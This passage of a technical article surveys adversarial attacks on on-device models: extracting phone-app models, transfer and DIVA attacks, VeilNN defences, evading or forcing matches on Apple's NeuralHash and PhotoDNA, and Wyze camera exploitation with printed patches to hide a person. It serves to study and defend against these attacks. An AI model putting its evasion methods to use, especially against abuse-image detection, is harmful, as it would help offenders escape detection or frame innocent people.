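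A stolen phone model is also hard to use for PGD, because phone formats normally let a model produce answers but not compute gradients. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, got around this by using similar public models. Many developers fine-tune a free model, meaning they take one that someone else has trained and adjust it to their task. The researchers looked for close matches on TensorFlow Hub, Google's library of such models, and built adversarial examples on those instead. They successfully attacked all ten apps they tried. A newer survey, Huang, Zheng and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), reports that a follow-up method succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. Other researchers have since written tools that convert phone models back into a form that supports gradients, so an attacker may no longer need a similar public model.

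### What an attacker still has to do

The newer survey, published in July 2026, gives a more sceptical picture than these success counts. It finds that many published attacks rest on strong assumptions about what an attacker can do once an app is in use. Taking a model from one's own phone is realistic, but feeding altered images to an app on someone else's phone is much harder, because the phone's owner normally controls what the camera captures. The attacker would have to tamper with the owner's pictures or persuade the owner to install a doctored app. The survey also describes extraction as far from trivial where developers use their own encryption and file formats.

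The objection about inputs is strong when the phone's owner is the victim, but weaker when the attacker holds the phone, for example to apply for a loan in another person's name. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection and more than 100 banking and loan apps that used models on the phone, some of them to compare an applicant's face with an identity card. They did not try to fool any of these checks, so their warning about false identities is an inference from what they extracted.

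Developers can make extraction harder, but the defenses add overhead. The 2026 survey reports that one tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights recovered by an extraction attack from 98.76 to 52.52 percent, but increased memory use by 28.1 percent. Another, MMGuard, makes a model useless without a key tied to its app. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up and worked on 37 of 43 apps. Both tools must let the genuine app compute the right answer, so an attacker who watches the app run may be able to recover what they hide. Trusted execution environments could keep the decrypted model out of an attacker's reach, but few app developers can easily use them.

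### One file on many phones

An attacker needs to extract a model only once, because every phone with the same version of an app normally has the same file. Many apps may also use the same file. Developers often buy face recognition and similar functions from specialist suppliers, and Sun and colleagues found one encrypted liveness model, from the Chinese company SenseTime, in 81 apps. They extracted models from 18 apps, which exposed 347 apps in total because the others used the same models and protection. Careful encryption by a bank does little to protect its model if an attacker can extract the same model from a photo app with the same supplier.

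The largest companies are a partial exception. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) cites Facebook's estimate that its models ran on more than 2,000 kinds of phone and tablet chip, which might require thousands of adapted versions. These versions come from the same original, so an attack on one may well transfer to others. They are also slow to replace, because phones connect irregularly and some keep running old versions.

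### Using the phone model against the server

Many companies run a large model on their servers and put a compressed version in their apps. Outsiders have only black-box access to the server model. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, December 2022) reports experiments measuring how much the small model helps someone attack the large one.

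They tested 19 pairs of image classifiers. Their main attack sends slightly altered images to the server and estimates the gradient from the changes in its confidence scores. The small model's own gradient provides a first guess, which saves queries. The researchers allowed 4,000 queries per image and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These are some of the results against a server model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

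| What the attacker has besides query access | Average queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,047 | 28% |
| A small model of a different design, trained from scratch | 1,508 | 67% |
| A separately trained model with the server's architecture | 864 | 82% |
| A smaller model trained to imitate the server's outputs | 752 | 85% |
| The server model with about half its weights removed | 15 | 100% |
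| The server model with its weights rounded to 8 bits | 14 | 100% |

The separately trained model is the fairest baseline, because an attacker with similar training data could build it without the company's help. Compared with that baseline, the small model of a different design gave the attacker no extra help. The danger came from pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. These are the two easiest ways to shrink a model, and both leave the gradients close to those of the original. Across the pairs of models compared, the similarity of the gradients predicted how easily an attack would succeed. The difference between 14 and 864 queries matters a great deal to a company that limits them, since 14 uploads may look like ordinary use.

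Hong and colleagues also tested two commercial services that produce a server model and a phone model together. On Amazon SageMaker Edge, the two models were functionally identical apart from quantisation and the software that ran them. Attacks there succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time with fewer than 20 queries.

The attacks worked much less well against Google's AutoML. Its cloud model returned only a label, and the phone model came in a format without gradients, so the researchers had to approximate them. The query attack succeeded on 20 percent of images with the phone model and on 23 percent without it. A one-step attack transferred somewhat better from the phone model than from unrelated models, but PGD did not. The weak results may be partly because the service accepted only whole-number pixel values, and rounding can erase small changes. The two cases suggest that the risk depends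 heavily on how a service makes its phone models and how much information its server returns.

The proposed defence, similarity unpairing, trains the small model a little further and penalises it whenever its gradients resemble the server model's. On a full-sized model, this raised the average number of queries from 29 to 3,412 and cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 15 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. On a quantised model small enough for a phone, the attack still succeeded 74 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, with 1,132 queries. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs, it succeeded 97 percent of the time, with 240 queries. A company can instead train its phone model separately, though this costs more and may make the model less accurate.

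### DIVA: fooling the phone but not the original

Compression leaves small differences between the original model and the compressed one, which an attacker can also use. Hao and colleagues quantised three image classifiers, each of which kept at least 96 percent of its original accuracy. But on between 6.3 and 8.1 percent of images, one version was right and the other was wrong. Their attack, DIVA, alters an image to cause this kind of disagreement.

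PGD normally increases one model's loss. DIVA uses the same procedure to increase a difference between two models:

$$L_{\mathrm{DIVA}} = p_{\mathrm{original}}(y) - c\,p_{\mathrm{phone}}(y)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{original}}(y)$ and $p_{\mathrm{phone}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the compressed phone model assign to the correct label $y$. The number $c$, normally 1, sets how much weight the attacker puts on fooling the phone model. Each step changes the image to lower $p_{\mathrm{phone}}(y)$ while keeping $p_{\mathrm{original}}(y)$ high. In one example, the phone model classified a pineapple as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2 percent confidence, while the original model still classified it correctly with 76.1 percent confidence.

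Companies usually investigate errors by testing the original model, so they may miss the attack. If a customer reports a misread picture, an engineer who runs it through the original will get the correct answer and may then blame the camera or the user.

Hao and colleagues counted a success only when the phone model was wrong and the original right. They tested 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value and up to 20 steps:

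| Attack on quantised models | What the attacker has | Success rate across three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | The phone model | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | Both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | The phone model | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither model's weights | 30.3–77.2% |

The third row matches the case of a stolen app. To replace the missing original, the researchers trained a full-precision model with the phone model's architecture to imitate the phone model, using 12,811 other photographs. The extra requirement lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. When the attacker had access to both models, DIVA fooled the phone model on 95.1 to 97 percent of images, compared with 98.4 to 98.7 percent for PGD.

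They also attacked a face-recognition model that could tell 150 people apart, again with access to both versions, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. DIVA is less effective against adversarial training. When the original model had been trained this way, the success rate fell to 12.8 percent at one setting of $c$, only slightly above PGD's 10.5 percent.

A company can counter DIVA by rerunning a suspicious image on the exact version of the model that the phone used. This is simple for an app with one compressed model but hard for an operator with thousands, particularly if it no longer keeps the old ones.

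### VeilNN: a different copy for each user

To avoid the risk of identical files, a developer could give each user a slightly different one. Retraining a model for every user would cost far too much, so *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposes altering copies of a single trained model. Its system, VeilNN, changes both the neurons, which the paper calls cells, and the layers.

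It first adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out. Suppose three new neurons always produce the same value $h$ and pass it to the next layer with weights of 2, 3 and −5. Their total contribution is $2h + 3h - 5h = 0$, so the model's answers stay the same. The new weights follow the same statistical distribution as the real ones, which makes them harder to spot.

An attacker might still find the cancelling neurons and remove them. VeilNN therefore adds random noise to the weights, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. This rewrites a layer's table of weights $W$ as

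$$W = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

where $U$ and $V$ hold sets of directions and $\Sigma$ holds a list of strengths, one for each pair of directions. VeilNN changes each strength by a small random amount and multiplies the parts back together. Every user's copy gets different noise.

VeilNN then rearranges the layers in three ways:

- Injection adds parallel layers whose outputs sum to their original input. One might pass on 0.3 of each value and another 0.7.
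- Decomposition splits a layer in two. A layer of 100 neurons could become one of 60 and one of 40, with their outputs joined together afterwards.
- Fusion combines two separate layers into one larger layer that does the work of both.

The cancelling neurons and rearranged layers don't change the model's outputs for any input, so they don't change its gradients either. They make copies harder to compare, but only the noise can stop an adversarial example from transferring.

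The paper's mathematical argument for the noise is weak. For a single layer, it ties the success of a transferred attack to the angle $\theta$ between the best attack directions on two copies:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^{2})\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{2})}}$$

$\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the altered strengths in the two copies, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same. The argument assumes the noise is small, but if no strength changes by more than 10 percent, the cosine cannot fall below 0.98. Any large protective effect must therefore come from stronger noise, or from small changes that build up over many layers.

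VeilNN had a large effect in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues built adversarial examples on one altered copy of a model and tried them on others. Across five kinds of attack, 49.19 percent of attacks failed on average and 81.19 percent failed in the best case, so about 51 percent still worked on average. PGD did better than average and succeeded 56.26 percent of the time. If a million phones each had a different copy, a PGD example built on one would fool about 560,000 of the others on average.

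These tests counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. VeilNN might offer more protection against an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer, but the researchers did not test that. The alterations changed the model's performance on its normal task by 3.29 percent on average.

VeilNN stopped somewhat more attacks than retraining, which takes more computation. As the researchers allowed larger changes to the images, the share of attacks that failed fell from 56.92 to 35.29 percent with VeilNN and from 44.29 to 29.83 percent with retrained models. Adversarial training stopped none of the attacks, even though Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier still got half its answers right under direct attack. A likely explanation is that this test counted only examples that had already fooled one copy of the model, and those examples would fool every identical copy.

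### An attacker with several copies

VeilNN's figures are based on an attacker who builds each example on a single copy. But anyone can install an app on several phones or open several accounts, and Zhang and colleagues concede that an attacker could reconstruct the original weights by comparing copies statistically. Averaging the weights of 25 copies, for instance, would cut independent random noise to about a fifth. The rearranged layers are meant to prevent this by making it hard to tell which weights correspond across copies.

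However, an attacker does not need to match the weights. Every copy accepts the same image and returns the same kinds of label, so the attacker can compute the gradient on each copy separately, average the results and use the average in PGD. The differences between copies partly cancel out, and what they have in common remains. If the gradients of any two copies have a cosine of $\rho$, the average over $m$ copies has this cosine with the gradient of a copy the attacker has never seen:

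$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the cosine rises from 0.5 with one copy to 0.65 with five and 0.67 with ten. It stays below 0.71 however many are used, so the first few copies provide most of the benefit.

The paper does not report a test of this attack, but one of its results suggests how well it might work. Examples built on the unaltered original fooled the altered copies 80.03 percent of the time, compared with 45.51 percent for examples built on another copy at the same noise setting. Because the original is roughly what all the copies have in common, an attacker with several copies could plausibly achieve a success rate between those figures. The attacker could also build an example on some copies, test it privately on the rest, and use it only if it fooled most of them.

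## Apple's NeuralHash and the limits of secrecy

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos. Companies normally run such checks on their own servers, where they can read their customers' pictures. Apple wanted the phone to do the first part of the check, an approach called client-side scanning, so that the company could decrypt only matching pictures, and only from accounts with many matches. NeuralHash, the model that did the checking, therefore had to be on every phone, which put Apple in the same position as the app makers described above.

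The phone would turn each photograph into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and other child-protection agencies supplied these hashes, and the phone held them only in encrypted form. Once an account reached a set number of matches, Apple could decrypt the matching pictures, and its staff would examine them before reporting anyone. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Apple's engineers said in public talks that this number was around 30. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

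### From a photograph to 96 bits

A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a list of cryptographic hashes would miss a picture that someone had merely resized. A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, as long as the picture looks the same. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how NeuralHash does this:

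1. The device resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A neural network with 1.8 million weights turns the pixels into a list $z$ of 128 numbers that describe the picture's visible features.
3. A fixed table of weights, the projection, turns the 128 features into 96 weighted sums, $y_i = b_i \cdot z$, where $b_i$ holds the weights for the $i$-th sum.
4. Each sum becomes one bit of the hash, which is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.

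Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures so that a picture and an altered copy would produce similar features, and unrelated pictures would produce different ones.

Each bit therefore comes from a linear classifier like the one with 1,000 inputs, except that its inputs are 128 features instead of pixels. A slight change to the picture moves the 96 sums a little, but most stay on the same side of zero. An attacker who has the weights can alter the picture so that a chosen sum crosses zero, which flips its bit.

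### The model in iOS 14.3

Apple had already shipped the NeuralHash model in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system. On 18 August 2021 the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that someone had found it there, and that it seemed to tolerate resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation (Schneier, 2021). The developer who found it used the name Asuhariet Ygvar, apparently a pseudonym, and also wrote a tool that converted the model to ONNX, an open format that lets it run on ordinary computers.

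A collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash, already existed when Schneier's post appeared. Cory Cornelius had built it from Ygvar's work, according to *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, an Educated Guesswork blog post from that week.

Ygvar warned that the converted model's hashes might differ from an iPhone's by a few bits. Small rounding errors add up across the network's more than 200 layers. Hashes also differed slightly between iPhones for the same reason. According to Educated Guesswork, this would be a minor problem for Apple because the system apparently needed exact matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too.

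### Forced matches and missed matches

An attacker can alter an abuse image until its hash is no longer on the list, then store or share it undetected. An attacker can also alter an innocent picture until its hash matches one on the list, then send it to someone who may save and upload it. That person could come under suspicion despite having done nothing wrong.

Forcing a match also requires at least one hash from the list. Apple's encryption was meant to hide the hashes, but anyone who already has a listed image can run the model on it and get its hash. Struppek and colleagues were also concerned that a government with access to the list could alter protest images so that they matched, spread them on social media, and see whose devices reported them.

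Preventing a match is easier than forcing one. If the system requires an exact match, an attacker can prevent it by changing only one of the 96 bits. An unrelated picture typically agrees with the target hash on about half the bits, so an attacker forcing a match has to push around 48 sums across zero while keeping the other 48 from crossing it.

Struppek and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in 2022 on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their stand-in for the abuse list was the hashes of 20,580 photographs of dogs, and they aimed each picture at the closest of these. All four attacks used the weights:

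| Attack | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Force a match with a listed hash | 90.81% | 1,190 |
| Change the hash, altering any pixels | 100% | 5 |
| Change the hash, altering only the edges of objects | 99.95% | 150 |
| Change the hash, altering as few pixels as possible | 98.21% | 3,095 |

The last attack altered an average of 21.5 pixels out of 129,600. Forcing a match often left patches of colour, some of them conspicuous.

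In the last three rows, a success means that at least one bit changed, which would not defeat a system that accepts near matches. The researchers therefore repeated the attack that could alter any pixels, requiring progressively more bits to change, up to half of them. It still succeeded every time, and when half the bits had to change, the altered pictures scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Accepting near matches would have made the attack take more steps but would not have stopped it.

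An attacker may not need the model to prevent a match. On 1.28 million photographs, edits available in any photo editor changed between about 1 percent and more than a third of the hash's bits on average, depending on the edit. Educated Guesswork pointed out that turning off iCloud uploads was an even simpler way to avoid detection, and concluded that the whole design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it.

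### Apple's second hash

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that Apple had also called the model's presence in iOS "expected behavior". Educated Guesswork agreed that the final version might differ, but expected attackers to learn its details eventually unless Apple made a real effort to hide them. Hiding them would have undercut Apple's assurances that outsiders could verify the system.

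Apple's stronger answer was that a match on the phone was only the first stage. Apple would run a second perceptual hash, whose design it would keep secret, on its servers. Only pictures that matched on both would go to human reviewers. Apple had left the second hash out of its original announcement and disclosed it about a week before the collision.

The second hash would protect innocent users much better than the first because an attacker could not run it privately or see its output for any picture. Its effectiveness would depend on how much it differed from NeuralHash. If the two hashes used unrelated features, a picture altered to force a match on one would almost never match on the other. If Apple had built them in similar ways, some forced matches might transfer, as adversarial examples often do between classifiers. Educated Guesswork guessed that the hashes had a similar structure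 but used different features, and suggested that Apple publish figures on how often they agreed.

The second hash would not prevent evasion, because a picture that does not match on the phone never reaches it. Human review has the same limitation, and a large number of forced matches could overwhelm the reviewers.

Educated Guesswork concluded that the collision did not change the situation much. Both attacks were obvious from the design, Apple had imperfect countermeasures, and the only real surprise was that a version of the model was already on people's devices. Schneier thought the plan had been "a bad idea from the start" and that Apple seemed never to have considered how attackers would treat the whole system, rather than just its cryptography. He expected someone to produce harmless pictures that NeuralHash would classify as prohibited.

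Educated Guesswork has the better case on whether the collision would put innocent iPhone users at risk of arrest. Someone trying to frame a user would have had to get about 30 forged pictures into the victim's uploads, pass a test that nobody outside Apple could run, and fool a human reviewer. Schneier's criticism is stronger on evasion, against which Apple had no clear defense except keeping the model secret.

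### Cancellation and later proposals

Apple postponed the plan after the criticism and cancelled it in December 2022, but NeuralHash remained on its devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted a copy from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. They also found that Apple had replaced the model on Macs around the end of 2023. Apple has not explained the replacement or disclosed the model's current purpose.

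Governments are still considering client-side scanning for encrypted messaging services, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Britain and the European Union have proposed it, and members of the European Parliament and groups of scientists have signed open letters against it.

Forced matches would matter more in such a system than in Apple's, because an end-to-end encrypted service cannot read its users' messages, and any match that lets the provider see a picture removes that picture's protection. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues point out in *Squint Hard Enough* that human review does not reduce privacy on an ordinary server, because the company can already read the files. In an encrypted service, a reviewer who clears an innocent person has still looked at that person's private picture. Users might also be unable to opt out without giving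 up the messaging service.

### PhotoDNA and attacks without the weights

The most widely used perceptual hash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, allows a comparison with a design that its owners kept secret for longer. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, and more than 150 organisations use it. Companies that want to use it must sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2021 a compiled copy leaked, which anyone can run to compute hashes. Microsoft has still not published the algorithm, so researchers treat the copy as a black box. (Unlike NeuralHash, PhotoDNA has no neural network and therefore no learned weights to steal.)

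Apple cannot log or limit queries to a private copy of NeuralHash, as is true of other extracted models, but someone first had to extract or leak the model.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used copies of both functions as black boxes and did not alter any pictures to make them match. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and looked for collisions, which are different pictures with the same NeuralHash. An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first accidental collision after about 281 trillion pictures. NeuralHash produced its first after about 70,000, and 12 in the whole collection. That is 12 out of about 20.5 billion possible pairs, or roughly one in 1.7 billion, the rate expected from an ideal hash of about 31 bits. Apple reproduced the results.

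Faces are the likely cause. On pictures without people, NeuralHash's bits were close to evenly split between 0 and 1, and the researchers found no collisions. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were strongly biased toward one value, and many bits tended to change together. These collisions are less alarming than forced matches because they can occur between any two pictures in a large collection, while framing someone requires a match with an entry on the list. They are also weak evidence of how NeuralHash would perform on actual abuse images, which the researchers could not test.

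Other researchers have used black-box access to alter pictures deliberately, estimating the gradient from how far small random changes to a picture move its hash. Jain and colleagues, at Imperial College London, used this method to prevent matches for more than 99.9 percent of images on several older perceptual hashes, including Facebook's PDQ. They calculated that accepting matches loose enough to make the attack harder would probably cause the system to flag more than a billion images a day. In 2022 the same group extended the attack to a neural hash similar in design to NeuralHash and reported that it worked on all 100 images they tried (Wong, Jain and colleagues, *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*).

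An attacker can also force a match without the weights. Prokos and colleagues tried this on 30 pairs of images, succeeding on 17 pairs within 20,000 rounds with PhotoDNA and on all 30 within 7,000 with PDQ. By this count, PhotoDNA, which is secret, resisted the attack better than PDQ, whose full design Facebook has published. However, at the settings that altered the images least, forcing a match with PDQ required changes about twice as large, and the researchers judged PDQ somewhat more robust.

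Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were significantly robust, and noted that this contradicted earlier work. Such results depend on how much an attacker may visibly change a picture and how close two hashes must be to count as a match, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to. For NeuralHash, though, Struppek and colleagues' success on all 10,000 photographs with barely visible changes is hard to dismiss.

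### The cost with and without the weights

In theory, the weights should save an attacker a great deal of work. A NeuralHash input contains 388,800 numbers (360 × 360 pixels in three colours), and an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass. Otherwise, the attacker must estimate the gradient from repeated trials, and the number of trials needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of input values, as Jain and colleagues note. In practice, a rough estimate is often enough, as it is with substitute models.

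Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, attacked four perceptual hashes with one general method. They used the weights for NeuralHash and only inputs and outputs for the others. Each figure is an average over 50 attempts:

| Hash function | What the attack used | Rounds to prevent a match | Rounds to force a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | Weights | 19 | 762 |
| PhotoDNA | Inputs and outputs | 138 | 551 |
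| PDQ | Inputs and outputs | 79 | 65 |
| pHash, an open-source function | Inputs and outputs | 122 | 239 |

Every attack succeeded except one attempt to force a match on NeuralHash. Preventing a match took four to seven times as many rounds without the weights as with them. Forcing a match took more rounds on NeuralHash than on any other function, even though the attacker had the weights, so the function's design seems to matter at least as much as the attacker's access. The comparison is rough because the four functions differ and a round without the weights involves extra runs of the hash.

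Black-box attacks also need less computation than before. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that the earlier PhotoDNA attack by Prokos and colleagues took about four hours for 20,000 rounds on one image. Their own attack needed 551 rounds on an ordinary six-core desktop processor, but part of the improvement comes from an easier target. They counted two PhotoDNA hashes as matching at a distance of up to 3,855, while Prokos and colleagues required 1,800 or less.

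Together, these studies suggest that hiding the weights makes an attack more work, but not too much for a patient person with a desktop computer. Withholding the whole program would be a much greater obstacle, but that isn't possible with client-side scanning, which runs on the user's device.

### Secrecy as a defence

Cryptographers have long held that a system should be judged as if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Prokos and colleagues apply this view to perceptual hashes, arguing that keeping a design secret is brittle protection and that security systems need public examination by people trying to break them.

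Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) seems to give the opposite advice. Its *Machine learning principles* tells developers to "minimise an adversary's knowledge", alongside measures for protecting stored models. Attackers often begin with reconnaissance, and details of a model's architecture, performance and training data all help them. For example, an attacker who knows which open model a company fine-tuned can try the kind of transfer attack that worked on phone apps. The NCSC also recommends giving users no more detail in a model's output than they need.

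The two positions are compatible, because a developer can give its own testers the weights and still tell outsiders as little as possible. The NCSC does not present secrecy as sufficient either. It accepts that attackers can sometimes evade a model using only its outputs, though with more difficulty. It also accepts that sharing information can improve security for everyone, and asks developers to weigh those benefits against the risks.

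Secrecy becomes a problem when the public has to trust a system it cannot inspect. Farid told the US Congress in 2019 that PhotoDNA's false match rate was about one in 50 billion, and the European Commission later repeated the figure. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no explanation of how he had arrived at it. In their own test at a strict setting, PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair among 202,599 photographs of faces and missed 24.1 percent of the near-duplicates. At a looser setting, it falsely matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8 percent.

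They conclude that PhotoDNA falls far short of the claimed rate of one false match in 50 billion, but that depends on what the rate refers to. If it refers to comparisons between two pictures, one false match among 20.5 billion pairs is within a factor of three of the claim, and a single match is too few to tell the two rates apart. If it refers to checking each picture against a whole list, the shortfall is very large. Researchers could have settled this years earlier if they had been able to run the program and read how Farid had tested it.

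Secrecy is also harder to restore for a model than for a cryptographic key. The owner of a stolen key can replace it without changing the rest of the system. If Apple had deployed NeuralHash and then replaced it after a leak, the child-protection agencies would have had to recompute the hash of every image on the list, and Apple would have sent the new model to the same phones.

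## The Wyze security camera and the exposure of monitoring devices

Apple and the makers of phone apps put their models on devices that their customers held. A security camera's model is also exposed to the people being filmed, some of whom would benefit if it failed. They can usually buy the same camera and practise on it. In 2024 researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, tried this with home cameras made by Wyze. A small model on the camera detects people in the picture, and the owner then gets an alert.

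### From public firmware to the model

Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *AI’ll Be Watching You*, describe how they took control of three Wyze cameras. For each one they needed the firmware, which is the software built into a device, and a way to run their own commands on it:

| Camera | Source of the firmware | Way to full control |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | Wyze's website | A hobbyists' tool, used on an older firmware version |
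| V3 Pro | Wyze's website, later the memory chip | A flaw in how the camera handled Wi-Fi names |
| V4 | The memory chip | The same flaw |

On the V3, the researchers found a folder of ten files for on-device detection. Two were readable text files that listed the model's five classes (person, vehicle, pet, package and face) and the confidence threshold for each. None was obviously a model, but one program library contained a large block of data whose name suggested person detection, and the loading code could read a model from memory as well as from a file. The researchers wrote a short script to parse the block, which gave them the model's layers and its input size of 448 by 256 pixels in three colour channels. The format was from the chip maker Ingenic, whose libraries, sample models and conversion tools were in a public GitHub repository.

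The camera downloads these files from Wyze. The researchers recorded their V3's internet traffic and saw that its requests identified a camera by details such as its product model and firmware version, which are public for every Wyze device. This let them download the V3 Pro's files before they had broken into a V3 Pro. They needed control of one camera to learn the form of the request, but anyone who already knew it could get the model without exploiting a software flaw. Wyze could have required each camera to prove its identity before a download, though an attacker could get around this by buying a camera.

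To run the model on the V3 Pro, the team still had to get into the camera. Its logs were encrypted, but the key was inside one of the camera's programs and was the same on the other Wyze cameras the team checked, much like the keys in Cortex XDR. Using the decrypted logs, the team found a flaw in the setup process. During setup, the owner shows the camera a QR code containing the home Wi-Fi network's name, and the camera inserted that name into a system command without checking it. A specially written name could therefore make the camera run other commands. Wyze fixed the flaw in January 2024, before the team could report it, but the team kept using it on its own camera, which it had not updated.

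Wyze had not yet published firmware for the V4, which went on sale in March 2024, so the researchers removed the memory chip from the circuit board and read it directly. They had practised on a V3 Pro because they owned several of those and only one V4. The V3 Pro's chip also held six model files that were missing from the published firmware, with names that suggested faces, vehicles and number plates. The camera kept working normally after the team deleted them, so Wyze had apparently exposed six models to anyone who could remove and read the chip, with no benefit from storing them there.

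### A flaw that came back

The V4's firmware contained the Wi-Fi-name flaw that Wyze had fixed in the V3 Pro two months before the V4's release. Zero Day Initiative's *Wyze Cam v3 Wi-Fi SSID OS Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024) reports that Wyze was first told of the flaw, in the V3, on 9 November 2023. Wyze's *Security-advisory* lists fixes for it in six camera models between 18 and 23 January 2024.

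HiddenLayer's *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024) identifies the new flaw as CVE-2024-37066. The V4 received the network name over Bluetooth instead of by QR code, and the injected command survived a restart. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 3 June, and Wyze acknowledged the report the same day. A fix followed on 11 July, after 38 days, which is reasonable compared with Palo Alto's seven months.

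Wyze's list of fixes covers conventional software flaws, such as ways to bypass the login. It does not cover the person-detection model or its downloads. The fixes make it harder to take over another person's camera, but they do not affect copies of the model that people already have.

### Using the camera as a test bench

The researchers first tried to run the model in a program of their own. Ingenic's library needs a special chip that they could not emulate on an ordinary computer, so they ran the program on the camera, where it drew boxes in the wrong places. Using Wyze's own software worked better. One program on the camera captures pictures and puts them in shared memory, and another runs the model and returns the labels and positions of what it finds. The team inserted its own pictures between the two. The results did not include confidence scores, so the researchers turned on the second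 program's debugging messages, which did. They could then send any picture to the camera from another computer and see the model's confidence scores.

HiddenLayer's team had the model's weights but used only inputs and scores in its experiments, without computing gradients. Having the camera let the team query the model privately, without limit, and see scores that the camera normally hides. Skylight had used Cylance's scoring component in much the same way.

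The team also edited the two text files. Changing the thresholds could suppress detections, and swapping labels made the camera report a person as a package. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), a report on the team's talk at the DEF CON security conference, treats this as one of the two main results. This is tampering, though, and requires control of the victim's own camera. An intruder with that much control could turn the camera off, but edited thresholds are harder to notice because the live picture still looks normal.

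### A printed car and a printed dog

The other attack did not touch the victim's camera. The researchers already knew from testing that the owner gets an alert only if the person score is above 0.5. They pasted pictures of cars, animals and other objects onto photographs of people, found the pictures and positions that lowered the person score most, and printed the best ones. Someone then held each print in front of their body while the camera watched:

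| Picture held up | Person score | Score for the pictured object | Person score with the picture blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.87 (vehicle) | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | 0.81 |

As a check, the researchers digitally covered the printed car or dog in the same frame and ran the model again (last column). The person score recovered even though the covered area still hid part of the body, so the earlier drop came from the picture's content rather than from part of the body being hidden.

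The effect was fragile. The dog lowered the score by 0.36, just over the 0.31 needed to prevent an alert, so a small rise in the score would have triggered one. The results changed with the distance and angle of the print, sometimes after only a slight movement, and the team concluded that the prints were not viable in a realistic attack. According to SC Media, the researchers stressed that their work was too impractical to threaten camera owners.

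That verdict is fair for these particular prints, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with the stolen model, because a photograph of a dog is a very crude adversarial patch. The team chose among ordinary pictures rather than using the weights to design a pattern, and it left converting digital attacks into physical ones to a planned second part.

### Patches designed with gradients

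Other researchers have designed such patterns, mostly for detectors that anyone can download. Thys and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch about 40 centimetres square that could hide the person holding it, and published the code. *PBCAT* (2025) traces what followed. Researchers printed a repeating texture on clothes so that the attack worked from several sides, and later shaped the pattern to resemble ordinary camouflage. (*PBCAT* itself proposes a defence, which is a form of adversarial training that uses patches.)

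A printed pattern has to work at distances, angles and light levels that the attacker cannot fix in advance. The usual solution is to simulate many of them and lower the average score:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{\mathrm{person}}\big(A(x_i,\delta,t_i)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch and $x_i$ is one of $N$ photographs of people. The conditions $t_i$, such as distance, angle and brightness, vary at random. $A$ pastes the patch into the photograph under those conditions, and $s_{\mathrm{person}}$ is the detector's person score. The attacker improves the patch in small steps, as in PGD, using the target model or a substitute. Averaging over conditions addresses the weakness of HiddenLayer's prints, which worked in one position and failed in another.

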